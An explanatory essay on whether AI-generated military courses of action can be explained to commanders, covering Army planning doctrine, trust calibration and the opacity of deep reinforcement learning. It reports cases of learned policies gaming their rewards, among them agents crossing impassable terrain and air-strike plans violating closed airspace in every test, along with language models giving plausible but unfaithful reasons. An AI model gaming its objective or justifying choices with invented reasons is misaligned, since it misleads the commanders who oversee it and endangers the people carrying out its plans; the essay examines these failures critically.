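# Explainability and commander trust in machine-generated courses of action

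## What is a machine-generated course of action, and what counts as explaining one?

A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for accomplishing a military mission. Armies usually draw up several and compare them before the commander, the officer with authority over the force and responsibility for what happens to it, picks one. The staff, officers who plan on the commander's behalf, do much of this work. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, a US Army body, staff members seek information in their own fields, assess how it affects the plans under development, and include it in their recommendations. Computer programs can now produce COAs in seconds. Explainability is the extent to which a program can give its users reasons for its recommendations.

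In an invented example, a brigade of a few thousand soldiers has to cross a river before dawn and seize a road junction on the far side. It can cross at two sites. The northern site has firm banks and a paved road on each side. The southern site has soft banks, a marsh beyond them and a single farm track, and every officer on the staff ranks it below the northern one. The planning system recommends the southern site and displays only a predicted success rate of 74 percent beside the recommendation.

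That number could have two very different explanations. The system may have detected something the staff missed, that the enemy also expects a northern crossing and has placed its artillery to cover it, which makes the southern site safer despite the bad ground. Or the simulator in which the system learned may treat marsh as road, so that the southern site scores well only because there is no penalty for mud. The commander should probably take the advice if the first explanation is true, but if the second is true, the brigade will lose vehicles in a bog under fire.

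### How a program arrives at a plan

How much a commander could learn by asking for the reasons behind a plan depends partly on the kind of program that made it. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) say that systems built on explicit rules are highly interpretable, and that the lack of interpretability in models that learn directly from raw data is a significant concern for armies. Most of the programs described in this literature are knowledge-based planners, learned policies or language models.

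A knowledge-based planner works from rules that people wrote down. The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, expands the commander's sketch of an operation into as many as 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, expected losses and enemy reactions. This takes about 20 seconds on a laptop, while a staff of three or four typically needs two to eight hours. The commander, not CADET, chooses the crossing site when sketching the operation, so only the commander knows the reason for that choice. The designers intended this, and they decided against one rival method partly because they doubted that users would be comfortable with a program that chose counteractions by a process they could not see.

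A learned policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent improves by trial and error. The state is the information the agent receives about the situation at one moment, such as the positions of all friendly and known enemy units. An action is anything the agent can do next, such as moving a company or opening fire. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that its designers attach to events they want or want to avoid. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a large collection of numerical weights, does the mapping. Nobody writes the rule down in words, and Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) call such networks "extremely opaque" in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*.

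Many agents also learn a value, which is the total future reward they predict. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The value of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the average of this total if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

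A value is a forecast of points, and a high score does not necessarily mean the mission succeeded. In *AGAMOTTO*, a project of the US Army Cyber Institute, Corbett (2026) trained a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy unit, 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy, and it lost points for its own casualties. After nearly four hours of training, the rewards had levelled off, averaging 7.75 per run over the second half of training, yet the table of results shows no enemy killed. Corbett attributes this to training settling early on paths that were only locally good. The reward for approaching the enemy may also have contributed. A squad that moved closer on every one of a run's 5,000 steps could in principle earn 10 points,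 slightly more than the 9.5 available for killing ten enemy soldiers and destroying the unit.

Someone therefore has to define the states, actions and rewards beforehand. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on generating and checking operational plans, lists this requirement among the limits of reinforcement learning. In the river case, mud affects the policy only if a designer put it into the simulator.

A value is also different from a success rate. The two are equal if the reward is 1 for accomplishing the mission and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Otherwise, to get a success rate, the developers have to run the plan many times in simulation and count the wins, and the count depends on the enemy they simulate. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, measured this dependence on 50 synthetic scenarios. Friendly plans won 92 percent of the time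 when the simulated enemy generated a single random response. The same plans won 82 percent of the time when the enemy generated eight responses and used the one with the highest quality score. The scenarios and scoring are too simple to show much about real battles, but any simulated success rate depends on the assumed enemy. The brigade's 74 percent was calculated for one assumed enemy, which the display does not identify.

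Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, are the newest plan generators. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo extracts from military doctrine and a mission much like the brigade's, which was to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. They played out the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The score rose by 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

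The model wrote its plans in seconds, and on average they outscored agents trained by reinforcement learning, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The plans also lost more friendly units, possibly because the model gave each unit one order at the start and never revised it. With two rounds of human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The prompt is more relevant here because it required every plan to open with an overview explaining why the plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable. A commander using such a system would get a paragraph of reasons for the southern site along with the plan, regardless of what had actually led the model to choose that site.

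### What a commander might be asking for

"Explain this" can mean quite different things. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, report that DARPA, the US defense research agency, counted a system as explainable if it could give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it would behave in future. Their sample user questions include why the system did something, why it did not do something else, and when it fails. A commander at the river might make four requests that are worth distinguishing.

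One request is for a general account of how the system works. A good answer would cover the simulator, the rewards and the range of situations in training, and it could expose the mud problem without mentioning tonight's plan. In the interviews behind *Questioning the AI* (2020), the need for a general account was most prominent where users had a quality-control role or could adjust the model. One interviewee could not imagine busy doctors stopping to read about the AI. A commander a few hours before a crossing is in roughly the same position as those doctors, while the officer who approves the system for service months earlier has the quality-control role.

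The commander may instead want to know why the system chose this plan. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, finds that people tend to want a general explanation of a system while they are learning it and explanations of particular decisions once they are using it. For the southern site, the explanation might be that the policy predicts artillery fire on the northern approach, and that this accounts for most of the plan's predicted advantage.

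Asking why the system did not choose the northern site is different from asking why it chose the southern one, even though there are only two sites. A list of the southern site's merits, such as tree cover or distance from enemy reserves, could be accurate and apply equally to the northern site. An answer has to compare the two and, ideally, identify what would have reversed the ranking. The staff would probably ask this question most insistently, because they had already settled on the northern site.

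Finally, the commander may want to know when the system will be wrong. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a successful explanation lets users predict what the system will do, including in cases it gets wrong. But a commander could also get such warnings from outside the system. If trials showed that its plans often fail on wet ground, the brigade would have good reason to doubt the southern crossing, even without learning why the policy picked it.

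An answer to one of these requests may be useless for another, and an answer that works for one person may not work for the next. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) argues that this is because an explanation is an interaction, not a property of a set of statements, and its success depends on what the recipient needs and already knows. For example, a chart of predicted rewards may explain the southern crossing to the engineer who designed the rewards but not to the brigade's logistics officer.

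### Understandable reasons and faithful ones

If the system gives the reason "The southern site offers surprise," any officer can understand it, and many would find it persuasive. But a clear and persuasive reason doesn't show that surprise had anything to do with the recommendation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written justifications to write one for each decision. The component learns to give reasons people accept, but nothing guarantees that those reasons match what the model did. In the river example, a text generator trained on officers' old briefings might well write "surprise" beside a plan that the policy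 chose because its simulator had no mud. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Such an explanation could remove the suspicion that the bare 74 percent leaves with the staff.

An explanation must be usable as well as faithful. A printout of every weight in the network would omit nothing about how the policy maps states to actions, but no officer could use it. A usable explanation has to leave things out, so someone has to check that what remains still reflects the decision. Researchers have no settled way to do this. They cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

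### Trust, reliance and calibration

Explanations are supposed to affect what commanders do, but the word "trust" is often used for both an attitude toward a recommendation and the act of following it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review, defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, here acting on the recommendation. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and lack of time. A commander might believe the 74 percent figure and still cross in the north because the bridging equipment cannot reach the southern site by dawn. Another might doubt the figure and still cross in the south because there is no time left to plan anything else. A questionnaire about trust would therefore poorly predict where either commander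 crossed.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the system's actual abilities. Trust that exceeds those abilities leads to misuse. For example, after the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Acting on a wrong recommendation is called overreliance.

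Trust that matches a system's reliability only on average is little help to a commander making a single decision. Lee and See add that trust should distinguish good performance from bad finely enough, and should be specific to the function and the moment. Suppose the system's advice is right nine times in ten on firm ground and five times in ten on marsh, and that it faces both equally often. An officer who gives it 70 percent confidence everywhere matches its average reliability but trusts it too little on firm ground and too much on marsh. A commander needs calibrated trust that varies with how often the system is right in the kind of case at hand.

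Explanations are one of several sources of such trust. Lee and See name three kinds of information that support it: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). A faithful explanation of the southern crossing would give the brigade information about process. A long record of good advice at similar crossings would give it information about performance, and the brigade could have that record without any explanation. Lee and See warn that trust based on only one of these kinds of information can be fragile. They also point out that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, so their account does not require an explanation for well-placed trust.

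Two questions about the 74 percent remain. The first is whether commanders would accept a strong recommendation that came without reasons, a question about behavior that experiments and experience can partly answer. The second is whether they should accept it, which depends partly on how good the system is at crossings like this one and partly on what a commander owes to the soldiers who have to make the crossing.

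## Why does military planning ask for reasons?

An officer who proposed the southern crossing would have to defend it to the whole staff before the commander chose. The US Army's procedure for this is the military decision-making process (MDMP). Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, calls it the primary planning process for division staffs, including after fighting has started. It has seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, and production of the order. The Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, sets out these steps, and *ATP 5-0.2-1* (U.S. Army, 2020), a reference guide for staffs, explains how to carry them out.

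In mission analysis, the staff works out the tasks it must accomplish, the forces it has, and the assumptions it must make where facts are missing. It also proposes criteria for comparing plans later, such as casualties or speed. According to the guide, settling the criteria early removes one source of bias, because officers who do not yet have a favorite plan cannot pick criteria that favor it.

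### From a sketch to a tested plan

During COA development the staff sketches plans on a map and assigns units to tasks. Every plan has to pass five screening tests:

- feasible: the brigade has the resources to do it
- acceptable: the result is worth the cost and risk
- suitable: it solves the problem, legally and ethically
- distinguishable: it differs significantly from the other plans
- complete: it covers the critical parts of the operation from start to finish

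The staff changes or drops a plan that fails a test such as feasibility. The southern crossing might fail that test if the engineers think a single farm track cannot carry the brigade's vehicles before dawn. They could judge this without knowing whether an officer or a program proposed the site.

COA analysis, usually called wargaming, tests the surviving plans against an enemy who fights back. Each turn consists of an action, a reaction and a counteraction. Suppose the brigade starts bridging the river at the southern site at two in the morning. The intelligence officer, who plays the enemy and tries to win, reacts by shelling the farm track and sending tanks to block it. For the counteraction, the staff improves its own move, perhaps by firing on the enemy guns and adding engineers to repair the track. The officer in charge then decides the outcome of the turn. A calculator often estimates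 the losses, and the officer adjusts the estimate for factors it omits, such as morale.

The guide allows 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each later turn. Two turns of one plan take an hour and a half to two hours, so three plans could take six hours.

The staff records the results in a synchronization matrix, a chart with time across the top and units down the side. Each cell shows what one unit is doing during one turn. The staff also notes the strengths and weaknesses it finds, so the wargame produces reasons as it goes along. It might note, for example, that the southern plan fails if the enemy blocks the farm track before the first tank company is across.

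However, a tidy matrix can suggest more foresight than went into it. The planning program CADET generates actions, reactions and counteractions by applying a chain of rules. For example, if friendly troops have to pass through another unit's lines within range of enemy artillery, a rule adds enemy shelling, which triggers a friendly response. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) reports that officers who reviewed the resulting plans thought the plans anticipated the enemy several moves ahead, although the program does not look ahead at all.

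### A decision matrix and what it hides

In COA comparison, the staff scores the plans against the criteria it chose earlier, often in a decision matrix. In one common version, the best plan on each criterion gets a 1 and the next best a 2. The staff multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds up each plan's results, and the plan with the lowest total ranks first. The following matrix uses invented estimates for the two crossing sites.

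| Criterion | Northern site | Southern site | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 120 (rank 2) | 90 (rank 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Hours to reach the junction | 5 (rank 1) | 8 (rank 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Vehicles stuck in mud | 3 (rank 1) | 15 (rank 2) | 1 | 1 |
| **Total with first weights** | **8** | **7** | | |
| **Total with second weights** | **10** | **11** | | |

With the first set of weights, the southern site wins 7 to 8. If the commander decides that speed matters as much as casualties and raises its weight from 1 to 3, the northern site wins 10 to 11, even though the estimates haven't changed. A weight of 2 would produce a tie.

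This kind of justification is useful because it explains why the staff preferred one site to the other and shows what would have reversed the ranking. An officer who disagrees can say whether the problem is the casualty estimate or the weight on speed, whereas the 74 percent on the planning system's display gives that officer nothing specific to dispute.

But the totals are based on ranks, which ignore the size of a difference, so the southern site would score the same if it saved one soldier instead of thirty. The U.S. Army guide warns that this method can make a gallon of fuel count as much as a casualty. It offers an alternative that gives the worst plan on each criterion 0 points, the best 100 and the others a proportional score in between. That helps with three or more plans, but with only two, one always gets 0 and the other 100, so the size of the difference is lost again.

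Weighting also leads to simple mistakes. An article in *Army Chemical Review* (2016) compares two plans, one ranked first on the more important criterion and the other ranked first on the less important one. The lower total wins. Doubling the ranks on the more important criterion gives the first plan 4 and the second 5, so the first wins. Doubling the ranks on the wrong criterion reverses the totals, and the second plan wins. The same year, the Army issued a change to its manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) to correct errors in the instructions on weighting.

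The estimates may be weak. The staff guide calls comparisons of combat power subjective at best. It gives three to one as the minimum ratio for a deliberate attack, but it also gives a defender just over a 50 percent chance of beating a force about three times its size. An attacker who only meets the minimum would therefore have slightly worse than even odds.

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives a more serious example from the Vietnam War, when US units exaggerated enemy deaths because their superiors measured progress by body counts. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success. Gallitelli objects to treating numbers as if they accounted for everything that decides a battle, but he does not want armies to abandon them. He cites research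 on 752 battles that supports the use of force ratios and casualty estimates.

The commander does not have to follow the matrix, and at COA approval can pick whichever plan seems best, change one, or reject them all. The guide describes the matrix as a starting point for discussion between the commander and the staff. That is probably right, since most of the useful information is in the estimates and assumptions behind the totals.

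### What reasons are for after the choice

After the commander chooses a plan, the reasons still matter to the people who carry it out. An Army order includes the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. It is usually three to five sentences long, and leaders two levels down have to be able to understand it because they may have to act without further orders when the plan goes wrong. Suppose the enemy troops at the road junction leave before the brigade arrives. The leading battalion should probably follow them if the purpose was to destroy them, but it should take the junction and stay there if the purpose was to open the road.

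A commander can write the statement of purpose for a machine's plan as easily as for a staff's, because the purpose comes from the mission. Explaining why the plan uses one crossing site rather than another is harder. If the brigade is crossing in the south because enemy guns cover the north, a patrol that sees those guns moving south should report it immediately. The patrol may not realize that the guns matter if it has been given only a route.

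Staffs write down the assumptions behind their plans. Under Army doctrine, an assumption must be likely to be true and necessary for planning to continue, and staffs keep trying to replace assumptions with facts. Broad assumptions can conceal narrower ones. In one guide's example, a commander who assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days also assumes usable ports, good enough weather and no enemy interference on the way. The guide adds that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong.

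Once the staff knows what the plan depends on, it can decide what to watch and what to do if things change. For the southern crossing, it might use drones to watch the enemy artillery and prepare to switch sites if the guns move. The staff lists such choices in a decision support matrix, which pairs each condition with an action. This approach fits a test Harrell quotes, which judges a plan by whether it helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens, not by whether events follow it.

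A program that gives only a number leaves out its assumptions, as the mud problem shows. If the staff had written the southern plan, they would have listed "vehicles can cross the marsh at road speed" among its assumptions, and an engineer would probably have objected within a minute. In the machine's version, that assumption is built into the simulator, where nobody on the staff is likely to look.

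Reasons also make it possible to hold someone responsible. The guide requires commanders to be able to explain risk to other commanders and to civilian leaders, including where it comes from and how they judged the chance of success. If a risk could endanger the higher commander's mission, they need that commander's approval to take it. Saying only that the system gave the plan 74 percent would be a poor basis for such a request. After a failed crossing, investigators could trace a staff's plan to the officer who estimated the artillery threat and the commander who accepted the risk. Even an ordinary military inquiry needs reasoning it can trace, and legal responsibility for a machine's recommendation raises further questions.

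### What official policy requires

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that its AI systems should be traceable, meaning that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. An inspector could reasonably cite this principle when asking how the simulator treats marsh, but it does not clearly entitle a commander to an explanation of each recommendation.

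Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. A program that recommends a crossing site to a human commander is not a weapon, so these rules would not normally apply to it, even though its advice could affect far more lives than a single missile could.

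Under the "explainability and traceability" principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, and NATO or its members should have ways to check and validate them. The strategy is more explicit about explainability than the Pentagon's five principles, but it does not define "appropriately."

US policy has since moved in two directions. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 noted that developers poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems, which makes those systems harder to use in defense. It recommended a DARPA-led research program on interpretability, the study of how such systems produce their outputs. In a strategy memorandum of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. He also told the department to use models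 free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The memorandum makes it easier to field systems that are still poorly understood.

### Do commanders really decide this way?

The MDMP assumes that officers develop several plans, compare them and then choose. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found a different pattern in the 1980s, when they interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions. In about four-fifths of them, the commander had recognized the situation as a familiar type and thought of a response that usually worked. The commander then imagined carrying it out, went ahead if it seemed to work, and otherwise changed it or moved on to the next idea. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

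In the same way, a colonel with twenty years of service might choose the northern site within a minute of seeing the map. The staff would then spend hours filling in a matrix to justify the choice. If this is common, the reasons in the matrix may be as unrelated to the colonel's choice as a program's invented explanation is to its recommendation.

There are signs that Army commanders also choose a plan first and compare afterwards. Brender, a retired major who taught the MDMP, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) that staffs are used to producing the plan the commander has directed along with "two throwaways." A matrix that compares these three plans will favor the directed one. Harrell reports that divisions in training exercises often go from COA development straight to choosing targets, without a wargame in between. Schuler writes in *War-Gaming* that COA analysis is the least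 understood step of the process and that units seldom practice it. These trainers and officers don't count how often commanders choose first, but their observations suggest that the process on paper is a poor guide to what staffs do.

When time is short, the Army already accepts decisions with very little written justification. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, a commercial summary of doctrine, describes a method for leaders to use during operations. They rely on experience to find a timely solution that fits the commander's intent, and they skip the decision criteria and the comparison of COAs. Much of the analysis may be mental instead of written.

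Officers have also worried that planning software would encourage command "by the book and by numbers" at the expense of intuition. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) list this fear in *AI on the Battlefield*, but they also point out that planning by hand takes so long that staffs can examine only a few options. Faster tools could leave more time for testing a plan that the commander already likes.

Klein's research supports using the time that way. He and John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, proposed a planning method in which the commander identifies a promising plan early and the staff concentrates on testing and improving it. The testing is needed because the commander's intuition is only as good as the experience behind it. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, agreed that skilled intuition requires a fairly regular environment and plenty of practice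 with feedback. Fire commanders may get both, but a colonel may never have crossed a river under fire, and the feedback from an exercise is only as reliable as its rules.

Asking a program to explain itself can mean holding it to a higher standard than a staff. The Army expects a staff's plan to state its assumptions, pass the screening tests and survive a wargame. It doesn't expect the colonel to describe accurately the thinking that produced the northern plan, and the colonel probably couldn't. A machine's plan could, in principle, meet the same standard even if nobody understood the network that produced it, so rejecting the southern crossing only because nobody can read the network would demand more of the program than of the colonel.

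But the same test would not give the commander equal assurance about both. The staff can assume that the colonel knows tanks sink in marshes, but not that the program does, so it would have to look for mistakes that no officer would make. The wargame could also mislead the staff when the program is right. If nobody on the staff suspects that enemy artillery covers the northern site, the officer playing the enemy will not fire it, the northern plan will win, and the staff would reject the better southern crossing.

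## Why do policies learned by deep reinforcement learning resist justification?

An engineer can object to a staff's plan for the southern crossing because the staff writes down what it assumes about the marsh. A policy learned by deep reinforcement learning comes with no such list. Many agents choose actions by comparing values, which they learn from one equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

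The left side is the value of taking action a in state s. On the right, r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and "max" takes the highest value among the actions a′ available there. An action is therefore worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. Where chance affects what follows, the agent learns an average.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) analyzes Q-learning, among other methods. In Q-learning, the agent corrects its values as it acts. Suppose its value for the southern crossing is 0.50 and the right side of the equation comes to 0.61. If the agent corrects a tenth of the difference each time, the new value is 0.511. After many such corrections, the agent has a useful number but no record of the events that produced it.

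### What 0.61 and 0.58 leave out

Suppose training ends with a value of 0.61 for the southern site and 0.58 for the northern one, with γ at 0.9:

- South: −0.02 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.61
- North: 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.58

The southern crossing brings a small loss at first, perhaps because a vehicle gets stuck on the bank, but it leads to a better position. The policy picks it because its total, 0.61, is larger. Someone who sees only the totals can't tell that the later position made the difference, since 0.07 + 0.9 × 0.60 also equals 0.61. In that case the southern site would score higher because of an immediate gain at the river, and the brigade's later position would be no better than in the north.

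A commander would want to know several things that the two numbers omit:

- whether the 0.03 stands for fewer casualties, a faster advance or more enemy losses
- whether 0.03 is larger than the error in the estimates
- what the enemy does in the predicted battle
- how often the agent trained on crossings like this one
- what change would put the northern site ahead
- whether the southern plan breaks a rule that the reward leaves out

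A policy's score can hide the fact that it breaks a rule. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained policies to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. The reward combined target destruction, aircraft survival and four smaller terms. By design, it included no penalty for entering closed airspace. In one scenario, the policies trained on this reward alone flew through closed airspace in all 600 test missions and scored about 0.70. Policies restricted to routes outside it scored about 0.665. A planner comparing those scores would see that the first policies did slightly better, but not that they violated the rules of engagement in every mission.

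### Where the reasons go missing

The most basic obstacle is that a value doesn't identify the future it came from. Yau and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent can go up or down, and a correct second move then earns 2 points on either route. The starting position therefore has a value of 2 whichever route the agent will follow. So in general, no method can recover the expected future from the values alone after training.

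The proof is limited in scope. It relies on cases where several plans are equally good, and anyone with the simulator can still run the policy forward and watch what happens. But that run may differ from what the agent learned to expect, for example if the enemy now behaves differently than in training. Yau and colleagues propose recording the expected future states during training, but this doesn't help an army that has bought an already trained agent.

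Reading the network directly is no easier, because what it has learned is spread over many weights. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate this with apartment rents. They first set rent equal to 2.1 times the area plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms plus 500, and anyone can see that larger apartments cost more. They then calculate two intermediate quantities from area and bedrooms, and calculate rent from those. Rent now falls as area rises, probably by accident, but few readers would notice without multiplying the formulas out. A deep network can have millions of intermediate quantities, and the nonlinear steps between them prevent anyone from multiplying them out.

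Payoffs may also lie far in the future. The value of starting to cross at two in the morning depends on the best action at five past two, which depends on the best action after that, and so on until the brigade holds the junction. The advantage may come from a move hours later that the agent has not yet chosen. Yau and colleagues observe that many explanations identify what in the current situation prompted an action, but not what the agent expects the action to achieve. "Enemy artillery in the north" might be an accurate explanation, but the commander still wouldn't know how the brigade is supposed to get from the marsh to the road.

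### An artificial commander at a dry river

The US Army's TigerClaw scenario shows two more obstacles, merged objectives and unfamiliar inputs, in a setting close to the brigade's. Army experts at the Captain's Career Course developed the scenario, according to *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In it, a brigade-sized force must cross a wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points, defeat the enemy and take ground on the far side. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues built the scenario in StarCraft II and trained an agent on 8,000 simulated battles, as described in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). In tests, the agent scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units, although the human played only ten battles.

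Crossings and enemy losses earned 10 points each, and retreats and friendly losses lost 10, as in the COA-GPT tests. Destroying three enemy units while losing two scores the same as destroying one without loss, which few commanders would consider an equal result. Goecks and colleagues warn that learned policies will sacrifice units for a higher final score, and that balancing the penalties is difficult. Bagci and colleagues' air-strike scores have the same weakness. In one scenario, a plan that sent the aircraft out in all 200 tests and destroyed nothing scored 0.349, slightly more than the 0.342 for keeping them at home.

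The TigerClaw agent received the battlefield as 20 map layers of 64 by 64 cells, or 81,920 numbers, plus 13 other numbers. Its actions were commands with screen coordinates. An officer thinks about whether the enemy can cover a crossing with fire, but no single input represents that. Druce and colleagues describe the same mismatch in a vision system that misses a pedestrian. People want an explanation such as "brighter clothing would have made the difference", but the system's inputs are pixels, and changing pixels directly can lead to misleading conclusions about clothing.

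In early experiments, the agent also sent armored units across terrain that was supposed to be impassable, so the brigade's mud problem has occurred in a real Army project. Goecks and colleagues note that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone studies the trained policy's behavior.

Studying a policy's behavior can also produce something like a reason. In a version of TigerClaw built in a military simulator, the learned commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, while a commander following doctrinal rules lost about 4. The researchers saw in replays that the learned commander fought with its tank and armored infantry companies and kept vulnerable units out of contact. An officer could use that description, although the researchers inferred it from what the units did and it might not hold in a different battle.

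### An agent that had memorized its moves

Getting reasons out of a policy is hard, but a worse problem is that the policy may not have found anything worth explaining. Druce and colleagues, a team led by the research company Charles River Analytics in DARPA's Explainable AI program, ran into this problem with the Atari game Amidar. The player moves along the lines of a grid, scores the first time it covers each segment, and loses if it touches one of five enemies. The team trained an agent with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values with a neural network. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level. Sometimes it headed straight for an enemy and turned off at the last moment, which looked like skillful dodging.

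The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, statements about what the agent would have done in a different situation. For example, the agent turned west to avoid an enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy hadn't been there. But when they changed the situation, the agent's responses followed no consistent pattern, and the explanations made no sense. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the fault was in the agent, not their explanation software.

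They tested this by removing some or all of the enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, and moving the player elsewhere. The score fell sharply every time. The agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for the rest. Druce and colleagues call its actions "fundamentally unexplainable" and compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, but has no idea what he would do in a scene the script doesn't include.

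Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already measured this collapse in performance. Filling in one line segment before the game began cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the level. After some changes, the agent mostly stood still. The altered boards weren't much harder, since agents trained on boards with a few segments filled in earned 77 percent of what the original agent earned on the normal board.

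The agent's value estimates were also wrong. On the normal board, the errors were small and split about evenly between too high and too low, but in unfamiliar situations the agent always predicted too much reward. If the brigade's agent has the same fault, its value of 0.61 could be far too high when the crossing is unlike anything in training.

To see whether other training methods did better, Druce and colleagues then compared DQN with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead. All three tended to do well in the environment they had trained in and poorly after even subtle changes, but to different degrees. In CoinRun, a game that generates many different levels, PPO handled 90 percent of new levels after training on 10,000 levels, and DQN handled 80 percent. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and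 the test positions varied much more than those in training. PPO kept the pole up for 500 steps in 92 percent of tests and DQN in 82 percent. MuZero did best up to 50 steps, the furthest ahead the team had set it to predict, but over 500 steps it came between the other two. It needed too much computing power for the team to run it on the more complex games.

More recent agents have similar weaknesses. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier. People improved on 13. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10. In Pong, agents had learned to watch the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, so they played badly when the opponent stopped moving. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels generally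 coped better but still failed many of the changes to the rules of play. Even so, IMPALA's average score across a wider set of altered games stayed above that of human experts.

### Would a simpler model keep the strategy?

A policy that has learned something general and plays better than any expert is hard to explain for a different reason. In the position paper *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) argue that representative real-world tests of such strategies are often impossible, so trust has to come partly from explanation. A common approach is to train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the original. They think such a model is unlikely to capture a superhuman strategy in any meaningful form. They also think that much work on explanation assumes an expert who already understands the problem and can recognize the right action, but that expert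 may not exist when the strategy is superhuman.

The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. If a short list of rules could reproduce the whole strategy, an army could use the rules and discard the network. But a commander may need much less than the whole strategy. "Their guns cover the northern site" would be enough to justify one crossing, even if it explained nothing else the policy does. The paper's evidence also suggests that people can pick up parts of a superhuman strategy. It quotes a professional player of the video game Dota 2 who lost to OpenAI's agents and said players now largely copy the agents' style.

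Andrulis and colleagues call for domain-level explanations that an expert in strategy can use without knowing machine learning. They borrow from scenario planning and ask for projections of future events and opponents' behavior, answers to "what if" questions, estimates of risk, and a warning when the situation is unlike those the model was trained on. Park and colleagues similarly think military planning systems should show how they derived each predicted outcome and in which phase of the operation an advantage appears. A staff gets much of this information from a wargame, and it would probably help the commander at the river more than a simplified copy of the network would.

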